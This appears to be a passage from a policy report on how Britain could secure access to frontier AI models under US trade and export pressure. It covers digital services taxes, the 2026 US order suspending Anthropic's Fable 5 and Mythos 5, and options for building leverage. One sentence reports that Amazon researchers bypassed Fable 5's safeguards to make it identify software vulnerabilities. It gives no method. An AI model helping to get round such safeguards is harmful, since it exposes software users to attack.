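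Another concession that summer worked better. Congress was considering a tax on investors from countries whose taxes it regarded as unfair. The G7 agreed to exempt American companies from parts of the global minimum tax on corporations, and Congress dropped its proposal within days. Unlike Canada's concession, this one was part of an exchange in which each side knew what the other had to do. Britain's October 2026 Budget put the resulting rules into effect, according to *UK Autumn Budget 2026* (Oh, Carli and Brown, 2026).

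Britain has kept its own digital tax so far. The tax takes 2 per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, and the trade deal of May 2025 left it in place. In April 2026 Trump threatened a "big tariff" unless Britain dropped the tax. Quinn writes in *They're trying to make a quick buck* that Trump was also angry that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, would not join the war against Iran.

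In June Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on any country that imposed a digital services tax, regardless of its trade deals. The wording, quoted in Lester's *Donald Trump threatens 100% tariff on UK over digital tax*, seemed to concern European countries planning new taxes. But in August the administration told Britain the threat was "not a bluff", according to Ventura's *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (2026). The British government then said it would discuss the tax. Politico, cited by Kirkwood, reported that Britain would replace the tax only once a global alternative existed.

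A letter from campaigners, published in Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), asked ministers to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies. The developer in the earlier example, with British sales of $2 billion, would then pay $40 million a year. Extending the tax would raise fairly little revenue and would give the companies whose models AISI wants to test a direct stake in the trade dispute.

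### American pressure over EU technology rules

In August 2025 Trump threatened countries with tariffs and with restrictions on exports of American technology and chips if they had digital taxes or technology rules that he considered discriminatory. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. The next month, after the EU had fined X €120 million, the US barred a former EU commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four campaigners from entering the country. American trade officials also named European companies, including Mistral, as possible targets for new restrictions.

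The pressure continued in June 2026, when Trump made a threat over European digital taxes. Kirkwood thinks online safety rules may anger Washington even more.

The EU has given way on timing more than on its powers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, but European companies had asked for a delay too, so it is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on time in August 2026.

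### Losing security cooperation

In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and paused military aid to push it towards peace talks. Ukraine was at war and could not wait to see whether the United States would reverse the decision. About a week later it accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed both intelligence sharing and aid.

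New Zealand kept its ban on nuclear-armed ships despite American retaliation. In February 1985 it refused a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States reduced intelligence sharing, stopped joint exercises and in 1986 suspended its promise to defend New Zealand. New Zealand wrote the ban into law in 1987 and still has it. An American warship visited under the ban's terms in 2016.

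New Zealand could withstand American retaliation because it faced no nearby enemy and the United States did not add trade sanctions. Britain's position is much closer to Ukraine's, because it has to worry about Russia and relies on American help with its nuclear missiles.

### Who received restricted models in 2026

| Date | Model | Who received it | Who decided | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
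| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected companies, mostly American, and AISI | Anthropic | None known for governments |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody, once Anthropic had shut them down | US government barred foreigners; Anthropic stopped everyone | None on other governments |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Some American organisations | US government | Security work by Anthropic |
| June | GPT-5.6 | Vetted partners | OpenAI, after talks with the US government | None reported |
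| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Selected American organisations, not AISI | Anthropic; officials suspected an American request | American tests first, by a US official's account |

Anthropic released Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws. The programme's named partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan. Cavanaugh and Singer report that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access, which would mean that the EU's AI Office and the testing institutes of Japan and Canada had none.

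The June order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on a Friday and covered even the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but the company ran that test itself and wanted the ban lifted.

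Lutnick later wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. In return for an end to the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to the letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The company also promised officials earlier access to its models, staff to help them and computing power for their tests. Washington obtained these commitments within 18 days, and they go further than anything Britain has been able to demand from Anthropic.

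No public evidence shows that the United States has withheld a model from another country to win a concession from it. The June order treated allies and rivals alike, and the September restriction concerned the sequence of testing. But Trump's 2025 threat linked technology exports to other countries' digital rules, so a future administration would have a precedent to draw on.

A refusal aimed at Britain would cost the United States little. The example developer earns $1 billion a year in profit from British customers, so 18 days without them would cost it about $49 million. Britain might not lose much from a short refusal either. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when users lost access to it, and they could still use Anthropic's older models. A refusal would hurt Britain more after its companies had spent a year building products on one model.

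Washington may find such restrictions hard to maintain. In the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption, but the software spread anyway and American companies lost sales. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) makes this comparison but notes that a frontier model is easier to control, because customers reach it through the developer's service and running one usually takes a data centre. That advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve.

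Export controls on chips give Washington a slower way to put pressure on Britain. A rule issued in January 2025 would have let Britain and 17 other partners buy advanced chips with few limits, while capping sales to most countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. A new rule could cap sales to Britain too, but chips already in British data centres would continue to work.

### What preparation would cost

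The easiest preparation is to find out which public services depend on which model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to do this after the June order, because internal tools and automated agents can send requests to a restricted model without anyone choosing it. Ministries could list their own dependencies before the next order and practise switching models for a day. This would take staff time and probably cause some embarrassment.

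Using several suppliers costs more, because each system has to work with at least two models. If all the suppliers are American, the arrangement protects Britain against a company's decision or a technical failure, but one order from Washington could stop them all. At least one replacement therefore has to be an open-weight model that Britain can run itself or a model from a developer outside the United States, though it may be worse at the task.

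Domestic data centres would let Britain run those replacements. They need land, power and expensive, mostly American chips. They also need voters' acceptance, and Kirkwood reports that the public largely opposes the building programme.

A contract can guarantee refunds, notice before a change and continued access to an older model, but it can't force an American developer to break American law. Solicitors Journal recommends reviewing the clauses on export controls, suspension and force majeure, which excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from performing. Developers would probably charge more for stronger guarantees. A guarantee signed by the US government would offer more protection than one signed by a company, though Washington has shown that it can easily suspend a non-binding deal.

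An anti-coercion law lets a government retaliate across several parts of the economy. The EU's law took effect in December 2023, after China blocked trade with Lithuania in a dispute over Taiwan. The Commission has up to four months to investigate. A qualified majority of governments then decides whether coercion has taken place, and if talks fail, the EU can restrict trade in goods and services, investment, intellectual property rights and access to public contracts. No single member can veto the decision, so the US can't stop it by winning over one government, as it might in a looser coalition.

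The EU has never used the law. In January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including Britain, over Greenland, Macron urged the EU to prepare to use it. Trump dropped the threat within days, but markets had fallen and NATO's secretary-general had offered talks about the island, so it is unclear how much the law influenced his decision. A British version would be a weaker threat because the British market is much smaller. It would also be slow to use, and using it would raise prices for British customers.

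Making the first steps reversible is an easier way to protect against retaliation. Britain could require developers to report incidents for a year, with the duty lapsing unless Parliament renewed it. If another country retaliated, ministers could let the duty lapse without having to repeal a law under pressure. However, developers may take a temporary duty less seriously or wait for it to expire.

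### Building leverage, specialising or aligning

Burnham has set up a cross-government AI taskforce, chaired by the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, published by the think tank British Progress, Coleman and Lawrence want the taskforce to build enough leverage to guarantee Britain long-term access to advanced AI by the end of this parliament.

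Under one proposal, "compute for access", Britain would offer American developers, who are short of sites and power, good terms for data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. If Washington restricted supply again, the developers would have investments in Britain to protect and so a reason to lobby on its behalf.

This would help, but not immediately. In June Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same day, and lifting it took 18 days even though it affected Anthropic's American customers. Britain would also start from a weak position. Coleman and Lawrence cite a Carnegie Endowment estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19 per cent less in Britain than in America, mostly because connecting it to the grid takes ten months longer. Some of the good terms would only offset this disadvantage.

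The proposed target for "sovereign inference" is more convincing. Britain would have enough computing capacity under its own legal and operational control to run critical public, scientific and national security systems if it lost access to foreign models. This would improve Britain's position without a deal, whatever Washington did, and ministers could test whether they had met the target by switching the foreign models off. Because the target covers only essential systems, Britain wouldn't have to match American spending.

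However, making access the taskforce's only objective would not be enough, because once ministers use leverage to buy models, they can no longer use it to demand that those models be tested.

Chatham House recommends specialising or aligning. Verification tools and AISI's tests are the best British specialities, but both are still too easy to replace. Specialising also makes a country more dependent on its customers.

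Aligning with the United States is quicker, and it may have helped Narayan win back AISI's access in October. But it did not protect the UK in June, when the order barred British citizens along with everyone else, and it did not save the technology deal.

Britain can also align with its neighbours. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that mid-sized states are stronger together. At their November summit, Britain and the EU agreed to launch a digital partnership early next year that could cover AI security. They also planned a dialogue on economic security, including export controls and early warning of supply disruptions. According to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*, Britain would have to ensure results consistent with EU measures in supply chains where the two agree to cooperate.

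This could make Britain less dependent on Washington but also less free to set its own rules. It might not protect British companies from the EU itself. techUK, a trade association, estimates that proposed EU rules favouring local suppliers could cost British companies about £20 billion in public contracts, according to ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*.

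### Whether to hold, trade or withdraw

Britain's digital services tax is a good case for working through the decision, because its value is known.

1. **Establish exactly what the other side wants.** Trump's June statement concerned countries that impose a new tax, while his officials' August warning concerned Britain's existing one. Ministers should ask for the demand in writing, including whether a lower rate would satisfy it.
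2. **Calculate how likely retaliation has to be before holding is a mistake.** The tax raised just over £800 million in 2024–25. Britain sells roughly £60 billion of goods a year to the United States. If a 100 per cent tariff halved those sales, and each lost pound of sales cost Britain 20p after workers and companies had adjusted, a year of the tariff would cost £6 billion. Britain should then keep the tax only if it thinks the chance of the tariff is below about 13 per cent. If Trump would drop the tariff after three months, the limit rises to 53 per cent. The halving and the 20p are assumptions, and ministers should replace them with the Treasury's estimates.
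3. **Ask whether conceding would end the pressure.** Canada's experience suggests that it might not, and Washington also objects to Britain's food standards and online safety rules.
4. **Look for a concession that Britain can reverse.** Ministers could suspend collection for a year and keep the law.
5. **Make both sides act at the same time.** The suspension would begin on the day the United States published a tariff exemption for British goods, and end if it withdrew the exemption.
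6. **Decide, and name the event that would reopen the decision.** Britain should hold if retaliation looks less likely than the limit, trade if it looks more likely and Washington offers something definite, and withdraw only if it looks more likely and nothing is on offer.

For now, Britain should probably hold its position. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers Trump had used for many of his tariffs did not authorise them. A 100 per cent tariff would therefore probably need a formal investigation into British conduct, which would give Britain some warning. If Washington opened an investigation, ministers should offer the one-year suspension.

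They could also ask for a written commitment on AISI's access in the exchange, since Washington would give up little by granting it. Access should not be the main thing they get, because a year of the tax is worth about 12 times AISI's advertised annual budget, and conceding so much for access would encourage Washington to demand concessions for it again.

### Signs that leverage is exhausted

A government that sees several of these signs should stop adding demands and protect what it already has.

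- Each concession wins another meeting, and the other side then raises a different complaint.
- Officials offer reassurance before anyone has made a threat. British diplomats told Trump's officials that Burnham would not target American technology companies days before he took office, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).
- Companies at home lobby their own government to give way. In June business groups warned that a dispute over the digital tax could cost manufacturers billions, according to Koopman (2026), in *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*.
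- Partners begin to negotiate their own exemptions.
- The other side has found a replacement for whatever the government was threatening to withhold.
- Ministers let their own deadlines pass without acting.
- A practice switch to the replacement models fails, and nobody has the money to fix it before the next negotiation.
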